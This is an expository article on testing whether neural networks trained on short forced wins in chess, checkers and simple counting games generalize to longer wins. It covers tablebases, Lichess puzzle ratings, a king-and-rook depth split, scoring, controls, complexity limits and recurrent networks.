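# Training neural networks on short forced wins and testing them on longer ones

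## Solved positions, forced-win depth and the question of depth extrapolation

Chess, checkers and many other board games involve no dice and no hidden cards, so under best play every position is either a win for one side or a draw. Computers have worked out the exact result for a great many positions, and how many moves each win takes. A researcher can therefore train a neural network (a program that adjusts its own numerical weights to fit examples) on positions with short wins, test it on positions with long wins, and check every answer against the known result.

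Training on short forced wins and testing on longer ones is relevant to a broader question, which is when training on easy problems produces competence on hard ones. This matters for supervising AI systems because people often have trustworthy answers only to the easy problems. A good score on longer wins doesn't settle the question by itself, since a network can reach that score in several ways, some of which involve nothing that would carry over to harder problems outside games.

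### A mate in two

White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is White's turn. (Letters name the columns and numbers the rows, with Black's home row numbered 8.) White cannot checkmate immediately, and the available checks only chase the black king around. The winning move is king to c6, which does not give check. Black then has only two legal moves, king to b8 and king to d8. White answers king to b8 with queen to b7, and king to d8 with queen to d7. Both replies are checkmate, with the white king guarding the queen.

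This is a forced win, a position from which one side can win whatever the other side plays. If White moves the king to b6 instead, Black avoids immediate mate by going to d8, and if White moves it to d6, Black avoids immediate mate by going to b8. Solving a position means establishing its result against every defence, so White needs only one good move at each turn but must have an answer to every Black reply. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives the same reason why minimax, the classical method of searching forward through a game, has to try every move, since a move that looks harmless can lead to a deep attack.

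Chess players call the example a mate in two because they count only White's moves. A ply is one move by one side, so this mate takes three plies. A mate in n takes 2n-1 plies, because Black has no reply to the last move.

### Depth as a recursion

The same reasoning extends to wins of any length. Let L_0 be the set of positions in which the player to move is in checkmate. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, two rules build further sets:

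- W_n is every position with some move into L_(n-1).
- L_n is L_0 plus every position that has a legal move and whose every move leads into W_n.

The player to move wins in the W sets and loses in the L sets. W_0 is empty. A position has forced-win depth exactly n if it lies in W_n but not in W_(n-1). The depth is the number of moves the winner needs when the winner plays as fast as possible and the loser delays as long as possible. The rule for W_n uses "some" because the winner can choose the fastest line, and the rule for L_n uses "every" because the depth is measured against the longest defence.

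In the example, the positions after king to b8 and king to d8 both belong to W_1, since each allows an immediate mate. The position after White's king move therefore belongs to L_1, and the starting position belongs to W_2. The starting position is not in W_1, so its depth is exactly two. A position in L_n must have a legal move, which excludes stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but cannot move. Stalemate is a draw, but without this requirement it would belong to L_n, because "every move leads into W_n" is trivially true when there are no moves.

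Some authors count depth in plies. In *Compressed Game Solving*, for example, Considine (2024) increases the recursion's index by one for each ply, so a mate in n enters W_(2n-1) rather than W_n, as it does here. The positions are the same, but anyone comparing depths across papers has to convert the indices.

### Retrograde analysis and tablebases

Retrograde analysis applies this recursion repeatedly, starting from the checkmates and working backwards. Whenever a program finds a lost position, it takes back one move in every possible way and marks the resulting positions as won. Whenever it finds a won position, it takes back moves in the same way, but marks an earlier position as lost only if every move from it leads to a position already marked as won for the opponent. The program stops when a round marks no new positions. Considine explains that this must happen in a finite game, and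 that every position still unmarked is a draw. The total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of positions, whereas the time for a plain forward search grows exponentially with the number of plies.

A tablebase gives the exact result, and usually a distance to it, for every position with a given set of pieces. The table for king and queen against king has fewer than 37,200 arrangements of the pieces after removing mirror images and rotations, and no win takes more than ten moves. Complete tables now cover all chess positions with up to seven pieces, over 400 trillion of them, and some of the mates take more than five hundred moves. Some tables record the distance to the next capture or pawn move instead of the distance to mate, and their recommended move can lengthen the mate. Only distance to mate matches forced-win depth as defined above.

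A depth experiment needs known results for positions beyond a game's opening position. *Strongly solved Ostle* uses the standard definitions, in which a game is weakly solved if a strategy is known from the initial position and strongly solved if the values of all legal positions are known. Checkers is only weakly solved, and according to Considine's survey, its solvers needed about 4 × 10^13 of its roughly 5 × 10^20 positions. Chess as a whole is neither weakly nor strongly solved, but a seven-piece tablebase amounts to a strong solution for the positions it covers, and an experimenter can draw training and test positions from any of them. With more pieces on the board, a forward search through every reply can still prove a short mate.

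Programs that build tablebases can have bugs, so the tablebases need checking too. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) solves two chess endgames by retrograde analysis, using a program written from scratch so that it shares no code or data with the networks under test. It then checks the position counts against an independent computation, and the longest mate against a value from a 1970 doctoral thesis.

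### Easy labels and hard problems

Easy-to-hard generalization is performance on hard problems after training only on easy ones. Researchers study it because correct labels for hard problems are expensive, and sometimes nobody can supply them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that even people who have or are pursuing doctorates can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, when no human supervisor could reliably tell whether the code is safe or does what the user wants.

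One response is to train on tasks that people can label reliably and hope that the model generalizes to harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) contrasts this with weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's unreliable labels on hard tasks. In the easy-to-hard setting, the labels are good and the only problem is that the test tasks are harder than the training tasks.

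Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that generalization to a task can't be measured directly if nobody can evaluate performance on that task. They call for research on stand-in tasks with a known ground truth. Solved games partly suit this purpose, because no person could verify a mate in two hundred by thinking about it, but a tablebase lookup can do so instantly. However, Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about tasks with no clear criterion of success, and chess has a very clear one. Experiments on forced wins can therefore show what happens when problems get longer, but not what happens when the standard of correctness itself becomes doubtful.

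Outside games the evidence is mixed. Hase and colleagues tested language models on four question-answering datasets and measured the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data also delivers:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy data, hard data or no data. The share was usually between 70% and 100%. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less encouraging result. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each dataset into ten difficulty bands, and trained on one band at a time. Gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, sometimes until the model did worse than with no training.

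The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since Hase and colleagues also saw signs of decline when the gap was large. But part of the disagreement is surely about the ruler. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty often say little about difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with it at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 in another. Forced-win depth escapes this particular quarrel, because it is a fact about the game and doesn't depend on who is trying to solve the position. (It is not the same thing as difficulty, for people or for networks.)

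### Depth extrapolation

The cleanest experiment uses a depth split, in which all training positions have depth up to some k and all test positions are deeper. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) use a similar split for language models in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. They train models on chains of facts, such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", with up to a fixed number of links, and test them on longer chains. They call success on the longer chains "depth extrapolation" and distinguish it from handling longer inputs, since what grows is the number of times the model must apply what it has learned.

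Proving a forced win requires more than following a single chain of facts to the answer. The proof branches at each of the loser's turns, and overlooking one reply can ruin it. A longer win does not necessarily require a larger input. A mate in two and a mate in twenty can involve the same three or four pieces on the same 64 squares.

Chess positions also share far more with one another than artificial facts do, so "depth extrapolation" needs a stricter definition here. It means success on positions deeper than any in training, beyond what surface patterns shared with the shallow positions can explain. This second condition is easy to overlook. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as harder when its shortest solution is longer. It interprets easy-to-hard success as a sign that a model has learned an algorithmic procedure and is not merely interpolating within its training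 data, but other interpretations are possible.

Scoring also matters, because long wins contain short ones. Suppose the training set stops at mates in four and the test consists of mates in five. After the winner's correct first move and the loser's reply, the position is at most a mate in four, which is within the training range, so only the first move tests the extra depth. Asking the network whether a position is won, instead of asking for a move, can be even more misleading. With king and queen against king, the side with the queen wins almost every position in which it has the move, so a network that always answered "win" would score almost perfectly at every depth.

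### What success could mean

There are four possible explanations when a network does well on deeper positions. It may have learned a compact rule or learned to look ahead, and either would count as depth extrapolation. It may be relying on surface patterns that shallow and deep positions share, which by definition would not count. It may also be using knowledge from earlier training, in which case we can't assume it had seen only shallow positions.

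Many forced wins, short or long, start with the same kinds of move, such as a check, a capture or a queen move to a square beside an exposed king. A network that has learned these patterns from mates in two will find some mates in five without calculating. Testing it on unfamiliar positions doesn't by itself rule this out. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) illustrates this with a network trained to imitate the moves of the chess engine Stockfish. The training data excluded every position with certain combinations of pieces, such as three white queens or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. On puzzles with these combinations, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, against 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, it still made legal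 moves 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. The 2% figure probably understates the quality of its play, since such boards may offer many good moves, but the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time.

Mészáros and colleagues take the legal moves as evidence that the network combines the rules of chess in new settings, which seems fair. But the quality of its moves is consistent with the network relying on stored patterns that work in ordinary surroundings and fail in unusual ones, and an extra queen leaves most of the board familiar. A better test would use deep positions where the usual patterns mislead, as they do in the mate in two above, where every check is a mistake.

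Some games have a short formula that gives the right answer at any depth. Considine mentions Nim, in which two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last object wins. The rule is to write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying. If the result is zero, the player to move loses; otherwise that player wins by making any move that brings it to zero. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to take two from the heap of three. The calculation involves no look-ahead, and apart from the extra binary digits it is no harder for heaps of thousands. A network that had learned this rule would extrapolate very well, but what it had learned would be specific to Nim. Chess has rules like this for some positions, such as counting squares to decide whether a king can catch a running pawn, but no known formula for the whole game.

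One possible explanation is that the network has learned a look-ahead step that it can repeat, so that more repetitions reach deeper wins, much as each round of the recursion extends W_n by one move. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) looked for such behaviour in recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. They trained networks on 9 by 9 mazes and tested them on 13 by 13 mazes. With the 20 repetitions used in training, the networks solved about half of the larger mazes, and with five more they solved over 70%. This explanation predicts that extra computation alone, with the weights unchanged, will raise accuracy, whereas there is no obvious reason to expect this if the network relies on a fixed store of patterns. The evidence is still indirect, because the additional repetitions could help without each one carrying out anything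 like a step of search.

Large language models are first trained on enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and only later on easy examples. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy data works so well because it draws out knowledge and skills gained in pretraining. Burns and colleagues hope for much the same effect, but list "pretraining leakage" among their experiments' limitations. The pretraining text already contained examples of human-level performance, which may make the models' abilities artificially easy to draw out. The pretraining data also included chess games.

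Comparing a model with its own baseline before further training helps, but a ratio can hide how much the model could already do. For example, with invented figures, a model might solve 60% of hard problems with no further training, 63% after training on easy examples and 64% after training on hard ones. Easy data then recovers three quarters of the available gain, although the model could solve nearly as many problems beforehand. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on positions of known depth avoids this problem. For a pretrained model, the depth of the chess in its earlier training is usually unknown, and splitting the later training data by depth does not limit it.

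## How positions are sorted from easy to hard

A depth split requires a forced-win depth for every position, which most chess data doesn't include. Researchers have therefore sorted positions by how often people fail to solve them, by solution length, or by exact tablebase distance. Only distance to mate in a tablebase is forced-win depth as defined above, but tablebases cover at most seven pieces. Human ratings and solution lengths are available for millions of positions from ordinary games. The three orderings differ often enough that a result found with one may not hold for another.

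### Lichess puzzles and their ratings

Most of the puzzles in this research come from Lichess, a free chess site whose public database held 6,057,356 puzzles in July 2026. Lichess picked out interesting positions from 600 million computer-analyzed games and reanalyzed them with the Stockfish engine, examining 40 million positions per search. This took more than 100 years of processor time. In a finished puzzle, the solver has only one good move at each turn, and any other move would leave them considerably worse off, except in mate in one, where any mating move counts.

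Each record contains a position, the solution, a rating and its uncertainty, a popularity score, the number of attempts, theme tags and a link to the original game. In puzzle 00sHx, for example, the stored position comes one ply before the puzzle starts. Black's king steps to d7, and the solver, playing White, checks with the bishop on e6 and then mates with the queen on f8. The tags include "mateIn2", and the rating is 1,760 after 72 attempts. (Anyone who trains on the stored position without first playing Black's move gives the network the wrong side's problem.)

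The ratings come from play. Lichess treats every attempt as a rated game between the player and the puzzle, using Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system that ranks chess players. If the player finds the solution, the player's rating rises and the puzzle's falls. A failure has the opposite effect, and surprising results move the ratings further than expected ones. In Elo's original formula, a player rated R solves a puzzle rated P with probability

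1 / (1 + 10^((P − R)/400))

A player whose rating equals the puzzle's has a one-half probability of solving it, and a player rated 400 points above the puzzle should solve it about 91% of the time. Glicko-2 adds a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (Miłosz and Kapusta, 2024) describes 4.2 million Lichess puzzles with a mean rating of 1,516 and a standard deviation of 543. Most rating deviations lie between 80 and 90, but those of rarely played puzzles often exceed 200. A deviation of 85 implies a 95% range of roughly 170 points either side of the rating.

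A rating split trains on puzzles rated below a cutoff and tests on those rated above it. In the chess part of *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above it. Ratings can change enough to move a puzzle near the cutoff from one side to the other. Puzzle 0008Q is rated 1,419 in *lichess puzzles*, a copy of the database on Hugging Face, which is a site for sharing datasets and models. A later copy on the same site rates it 1,257. Two other puzzles changed by less than 30 points between the copies, and a puzzle rated 2,200 is unlikely ever to drop below 1,385, so the split is still usable despite some uncertainty near the cutoff.

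A bigger problem is that the ratings may not measure how much computation a puzzle needs. In their other two tasks, cumulative sums of bits and mazes, Schwarzschild and colleagues could define harder problems as larger ones. For chess they assumed that higher-rated puzzles require more memory or computation, but they warned that the ratings "may be weak surrogates for algorithmic complexity". The warning seems justified. People can miss a two-move mate because it starts with a quiet move, yet find a four-move mate because every move is a check with one legal reply. Among the sample records that Lichess prints, two puzzles have two-move solutions, rated 998 and 1,760. A cut at 1,385 would put the first in the training set and the second in the test set, even though their solutions are the same length.

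### Solution length and mate tags

Sorting by the number of moves in the solution looks like an easy repair. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* page gives counts by length and, separately, by mate tag:

| Solver's moves | All puzzles | Mates | Share that are mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 836,219 | 788,962 | 94% |
| 2 | 3,015,722 | 735,843 | 24% |
| 3 | 1,488,835 | 179,232 | 12% |
| 4 or more | 472,084 | 31,898 | 7% |

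Nearly all one-move puzzles are checkmates, but in most longer puzzles the goal is to win material. A network trained on one-move puzzles and tested on longer ones would therefore have to perform a different task, as well as find longer solutions.

For puzzles that don't end in mate, solution length doesn't measure forced-win depth. Lichess tags such a puzzle "advantage" if the solver comes out ahead by the equivalent of two to six pawns, and "crushing" if the lead is larger. The recorded line stops there, although checkmate may be thirty moves away and a two-pawn lead may not be a forced win.

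The mate tags are much closer to what a depth experiment needs. Training on mates in one and two and testing on everything longer would give 1,524,805 training puzzles and 211,130 test puzzles. However, 85% of the test puzzles would be mates in three, one move beyond the training range, and only 5,648 would be mates in five or more. Stockfish also skips many unpromising moves to save time, so it can miss a shorter mate. This is presumably rare for short mates, since each search covers 40 million positions, and an exhaustive search can check them. The rule of one good move per turn also excludes positions with several good ways to win, so puzzle mates are an unusual sample of all mates, and a network could learn to rely on there being a single good move.

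Longer puzzles tend to have higher ratings, but there is little published evidence on how strong the correlation is. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* describes a 2026 puzzle generator that takes a theme and a target rating as inputs. The target rating had little extra effect on the generator's success because themes and ratings are correlated. A mate in one, for example, almost never has a high rating. A user's analysis on Lichess also found that mates in one are quite easy and long puzzles are harder. Neither source gives a correlation coefficient.

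The choice of sample can make the relation between rating and solution length look much tighter than it is. For *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) selected 1,118 Lichess puzzles with solutions of one to five moves and ratings from 400 to 2,800. In their sample, all the one- and two-move puzzles have ratings below 2,000 and all the longer ones have ratings above it. Lichess as a whole has no such boundary; puzzle 00008, for instance, has a three-move solution and a rating in the low 1,900s. The language models they tested solved higher-rated puzzles less often, but with this sample the effect of length can't be separated from that of whatever else makes a puzzle hard for people. Lesort and colleagues caution against treating rating and length as independent factors.

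### A depth split with king and rook against king

With a tablebase, an experimenter can split positions directly by forced-win depth. *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)* (Bain and van Hoff, 1994) is a small, convenient example with 28,056 positions, all with Black to move. For each position, it gives the column and row of each of the three pieces and a label that is either "draw" or the number of moves White needs to win, from zero to sixteen. Zero means that Black is already in checkmate. In the recursive notation above, a position with label n belongs to L_n but not to L_(n-1).

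Suppose a network trains on depths 0 to 8 and faces depths 9 to 16 in the test. The documentation file gives these counts:

| Training depth | Positions | Test depth | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 9 | 1,712 |
| 1 | 78 | 10 | 1,985 |
| 2 | 246 | 11 | 2,854 |
| 3 | 81 | 12 | 3,597 |
| 4 | 198 | 13 | 4,194 |
| 5 | 471 | 14 | 4,553 |
| 6 | 592 | 15 | 2,166 |
| 7 | 683 | 16 | 390 |
| 8 | 1,433 | | |
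| **Total** | **3,809** | **Total** | **21,451** |

The remaining 2,796 positions are draws, for a total of 28,056. The cut is halfway along the scale, but the training set contains only 15% of the won positions because long wins are far more common than short ones in this endgame. An experimenter must also decide how to handle the draws, which have no depth.

Bain and van Hoff computed the labels by retrograde analysis. They don't guarantee that the database is correct, but its counts match those of one that M. R. B. Clarke described in 1977. Researchers have used the database for learning experiments since the early 1990s, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository distributes it as *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994).

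### What else changes with depth

King and rook can only checkmate a bare king at the edge of the board. In short wins the black king is therefore usually at or near the edge already, while in many of the longest wins White still has to drive it there from the middle. Because of this difference, results on the deeper positions may reveal little about look-ahead. A network could estimate depth from the black king's distance to the edge without calculating any moves, which would raise its score somewhat. It could also fail because few of its training positions had the black king in the middle of the board.

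The network's output format can determine the test result, whatever the network has learned about chess. The dataset has eighteen labels, and a standard classifier has one output for each. Training on depths 0 to 8 pushes down the outputs for "nine" to "sixteen" on every example, so test accuracy on those depths will be close to zero. A network that outputs a single number can predict a depth it hasn't seen, but its accuracy then depends partly on how it extrapolates beyond the numbers in its training data.

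Asking for a move avoids the problem, because the possible moves are of the same kind at every depth. The dataset doesn't contain moves, but a program can work them out. The program takes a position with White to move, plays each legal move and looks up the depth of the resulting position, which has Black to move. The best moves lead to the lowest depth.

Mirror images are a common worry in board-game data because a position and its reflection are the same problem. They can't leak across a depth split, since both always have the same depth, but they can leak across a random split, which some of the controls below need. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained image- and video-generating models to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard, then tested them on transformed puzzles. Reflecting the board from left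 to right lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 4 percentage points, and swapping the colours changed it by at most 1.2 points, so leaked mirror images could help such a model almost as much as exact copies.

The king-and-rook dataset already contains only one version of each position. According to OpenML's *kropt* (2014), a listing of the same data on another dataset-sharing site, the white king appears on only four columns and four rows. After removing rotations and reflections, 441 placements of the two kings each leave 62 squares for the rook. In another 21 placements, both kings stand on the same long diagonal, so reflecting the board across it doesn't move them, and only 34 distinct rook squares remain. This gives 441 × 62 + 21 × 34 = 28,056 positions, which matches the dataset's total and confirms that no duplicates remain.

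Another kind of overlap is unavoidable, because long wins contain short ones and this training set contains every position of depth 0 to 8. From a position of depth 12, White needs twelve moves to mate against the longest defence. After the fourth move, every remaining position in that line is in the training set or is a reflection of one that is, so at most a third of the moves test anything new.

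The overlap between training and test sets is smaller with puzzles, and experimenters can measure it. Razlighi and colleagues never put puzzles from the same game in both sets, but still found 17 of their 10,000 test positions as later positions in the solutions to their three million training puzzles. In a depth split, the solution to a test puzzle can instead contain training positions, since the last two moves of a mate in five are a mate in two that could also be a training example.

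### Choosing what to score

The simplest score is whether the network finds the first move. Schwarzschild and colleagues use it for their rating split, and their training labels also contain only the first move, however long the solution is. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of tests for language models, also scores the first move and leaves out puzzles with solutions of six or more plies. A first-move score treats short and long puzzles equally, but the network can be right for a poor reason, for example by giving a check that happens to begin the winning line.

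Scoring the whole line makes lucky success less likely. Lesort and colleagues show the model each of the solver's positions separately and count the puzzle as solved only if every answer matches the recorded move. But this score falls with length even if the quality of each move doesn't. With 90% accuracy per move and independent errors, the chance of getting a whole line right is 0.9^n:

- one move: 90%
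- two moves: 81%
- three moves: 73%
- four moves: 66%
- five moves: 59%

A graph of these figures would seem to show ability falling steadily with depth, although the simulated player is equally good at every move.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in difficult puzzles, a single failed puzzle contains several of them, and the whole-line score falls more slowly as the lines get longer than it would with independent errors. Experimenters can check whether the moves themselves get worse by also reporting accuracy for each move separately.

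Scoring answers against a single recorded move can also mark good moves wrong. Lichess accepts any mate in one, but a program that compares the answer with the stored solution may reject a different mate. In tablebase positions, several moves often win equally fast, and fair scoring should count them all as correct. Even a network that finds every move in the recorded line has been tested against only one defence.

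A third option is to score whether the network correctly labels a position as a win or a draw. As with king and queen against king, this is nearly useless, because always answering "win" would score 90% on the whole dataset and 100% on the deep test set, which contains no draws. A stricter test is whether the network's move keeps the win, but this can still be lenient. Razlighi and colleagues also tested their models on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In one of their hard positions, six of the seven columns preserve the win. Over 1,000 hard positions, their image model kept the result 67.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a rule that looks only one move ahead. In the rook endgame, White can keep the win for a long time without making progress, simply by keeping the rook safe and avoiding stalemate.

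The best test of depth extrapolation is probably whether the network gets the first move right, counting every move that wins as fast as possible as correct. Where a tablebase is available, it is also useful to record how many moves a mistake adds to the win, because lengthening a twelve-move win to thirteen is quite different from losing the rook.

### Controls for a depth split

Material, meaning the pieces on the board, is the first thing to hold constant. No win with king and queen against king takes more than ten moves, while wins with a rook can take sixteen. If an experimenter combined the two tables and tested on everything above ten moves, no test position would contain a queen. The king-and-rook dataset avoids this problem because every position has the same three pieces, but material varies in mixed endgames and puzzles. Experimenters can also match positions by the black king's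 square, for instance by comparing shallow and deep positions in which the king stands on the edge.

A low score on deep positions means little unless we know how well the same network could have done. The usual comparison is with a second network of the same design, trained on all depths, whose score serves as a ceiling. If it reaches only 60% at depth 14, 55% from the network trained on shallow positions is a good result. The ceiling network should train on the same number of positions, since otherwise it would also benefit from more data. In the rook endgame that means about 3,800 positions drawn from all depths, with the test positions held out. Because this split is random, positions of equal depth fall in both sets, and a test position may be the mirror image of a training position.

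A baseline that uses only shallow patterns shows how much of the score requires no look-ahead. For the rook endgame, it could be a simple formula based on the distance between the kings and the black king's distance from the edge. For puzzles, Razlighi and colleagues found the training position that differed from the test puzzle on the fewest squares and copied its move. This solved 18.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 56.0% for their image model. When the two positions differed on at most four squares, copying solved 52.9% and the model 61.9%. When they differed on 13 to 16 squares, copying solved only 8.7%, while the model solved 50.4%.

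Beating such a baseline is necessary but not enough, because a network can store patterns far more general than whole boards. Razlighi and colleagues therefore also moved or removed a single piece and used Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed. Their model kept its original move on 82.3% of the boards where that move was still best, and on 35.3% of those where it no longer was. For copying, these two rates differed by only about four points. The test shows that the model responds to details that matter, but it doesn't measure how far ahead the model looks. Running the test separately on short and long wins would make it a better control for depth.

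Finally, results should be reported separately for each depth. Depths 12 to 14 supply 58% of the test positions in the rook endgame, so a pooled average mostly describes them. A network that did well at depth 9 and then got sharply worse could have the same average as one that declined slowly. The extreme depths also need wider error bars. An accuracy of 50% on the 390 positions at depth 16 has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, compared with one and a half at depth 14. The number of legal moves and of equally good moves can also vary with depth, so each depth needs its own chance level, which is the score of a player who picks legal moves at random.

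## What a network must compute to see a longer forced win

A network trained on short forced wins might extrapolate to longer ones because the recursion for forced wins applies the same two rules at every depth. Going from mates in two to mates in three takes the same step as going from mates in twenty to mates in twenty-one, so a network that learned this step could find longer wins by repeating it. However, the network may lack the layers or memory to repeat the step often enough, or it may instead learn one of the many other rules that fit short wins without using this step.

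### The cost of repeating the step

Retrograde analysis works on a table of all positions, but a network receives a single position and has to work out the rest. If each side always has 30 legal moves, a mate in two involves 30^3 = 27,000 lines of play, and a mate in five about 20 trillion. Even a network that always guessed the winner's moves correctly would have 30^4 = 810,000 combinations of replies to check in a mate in five. A program can examine the lines one after another, which takes little memory but a great many steps, or all together, which takes few steps but a great deal of memory. A network that repeats one block of layers a few dozen times can afford neither, so on a full board it would have to ignore most moves. (Real mating attacks often leave the loser only one or two replies, which helps a lot.)

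A table of every position is easier to fit in a network when the endgame is small. The recurrent chess networks described below store 512 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 32,768 in all. The king-and-rook dataset has 28,056 positions, so such a network has room for one number per position and could in principle extend the whole table by one move per iteration. However, there is no obvious reason why training would produce this method.

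A more basic limit on a feed-forward network is its depth. If each layer handles one ply, 15 layers can reach a mate in eight at most. The network would probably fail well before that, because each layer has its own weights. Mates in one to three take at most five plies, so training on them does not require the other ten layers to learn the step. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every iteration, so whatever it learns for the fifth is also available for the fifteenth.

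### What complexity theory rules out

Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows logarithmically with input length can solve only problems in a class called uniform TC^0. These are problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve, using gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on.

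Most researchers believe that TC^0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time. If so, a fixed-depth transformer can't exactly solve the hardest problems in P on inputs of every size. One such problem is deciding who wins a game when the input lists all its positions and moves, which is what retrograde analysis does.

Some related problems need few layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a looped transformer can decide whether two points in a graph are connected if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. This is plausible because a program that knows which points are two links apart can combine those results to find points four links apart, then eight. No comparable shortcut is known for forced wins, where the player must have some winning move after every reply. A general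 shortcut would disprove a standard conjecture about which problems parallel computers can speed up.

Chess on larger boards is harder still. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n by n board is EXPTIME-complete, according to *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine, 2012), so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. This rules out exact play by fixed-depth transformers and by recurrent networks of moderate size that run for only a polynomial number of iterations.

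None of these results strictly applies to the ordinary 8 by 8 board, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Demaine notes that standard checkers is finite, so a program could in theory play it perfectly in constant time, and the same is true of chess. Such a program could use an astronomically large lookup table instead of searching. For smaller problems, realistic networks can be deep enough. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to determine connectivity among up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for about 2.1 billion.

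The theorems also concern whether a network can answer correctly on every input, whereas an experiment measures the share of test positions it gets right. The theorems give a reason to expect networks to do worse as wins get longer, but they don't predict the depth at which the decline starts.

### Three rules that fit the same training data

A simple game illustrates how little we can infer from short wins about what a network has learned. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap is a multiple of four, the player to move loses against correct play, because the opponent can always take enough counters to make the round's total four. From any other heap, the winning move is to take the remainder after dividing the heap size by four.

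A heap of 4q + r, where r is 1, 2 or 3, takes 2q + 1 plies to win. The winner first removes r counters, and then each side makes one move for each of the q remaining groups of four. Heaps of 1 to 3 therefore take one ply, heaps of 5 to 7 take three, and heaps of 9 to 11 take five.

Suppose a network trains on heaps up to 12 and gets every one right. It could have stored twelve separate answers, or learned the multiple-of-4 rule. It could also have learned to work backwards from the empty heap, with each iteration labelling the next three winning heaps and the losing heap after them. The training data can't distinguish these possibilities, but they lead to different behaviour on larger heaps:

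| What the network learned | Heap of 14 | Heap of 102 | Effect of more iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No stored answer | No stored answer | None |
| Multiple-of-4 rule | Takes 2 | Takes 2 | None |
| Backward search | Takes 2 after 4 iterations | Takes 2 after 26 iterations | Four more heaps per iteration |

If the backward search always stops after the three iterations needed in training, it does no better than the lookup table on heaps above 12. The multiple-of-4 rule works on all of these larger heaps, so, like the binary rule for Nim, it would let a network extrapolate to longer wins without any look-ahead.

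Other rules also fit the training data, such as "a heap is lost if it is a multiple of 4 but not of 16". This rule gives the right answer for every heap up to 15 and first fails at 16, so it would pass a test on heaps of 13 to 15. Depth labels wouldn't settle the matter either, because the number of moves the winner needs is also a simple function of the heap size, q + 1.

A fixed-depth transformer can represent the multiple-of-4 rule. In a 2025 proof, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a seven-layer transformer that computes quotients and remainders of integers no larger than the current position in the input. If the input shows the heap as a row of counters, seven layers plus a little extra computation are enough for any heap size. The construction does not establish whether training would find those weights.

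Testing with different numbers of iterations would help distinguish search from the compact rule. The network could also be given the maximum number of counters a player may take as an input, with that maximum changed from three to four at test time. A general backward search would still work, but a network that had learned only multiples of four would give wrong answers.

Having many possible moves doesn't by itself make a game hard. Fraenkel, the mathematician who worked on the n by n result, points out that even moderate-sized games of Nim can have more possible moves than chess and still have a very easy winning strategy. His theorem rules out an efficient rule for boards of every size, but not for the 8 by 8 board. A compact rule covering all of chess still seems unlikely, so the more realistic worry is that a network stores patterns that short and long wins share.

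### A block that repeats

The recurrent design most relevant to chess comes from Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. It has three parts. An input layer p turns the problem x into a grid of numbers called features. A block r of four convolutional layers then updates the features, and the network applies this same block m times. Finally, three output layers h turn the features into an answer. Without any additions, the whole network is

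f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

where r^m means m applications of r. Training uses up to 30 iterations, but at test time m can be any number, since more iterations need no new weights.

In this basic version the block sees the original problem only through the features it inherits. Small errors can build up over many iterations until the features no longer describe the problem correctly. Recall solves this by giving the block a fresh copy of the input each time, so that iteration k computes

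features_k = r(features_(k−1), x)

For a chess position, this means that the block always has the actual board available, however much its intermediate results have drifted.

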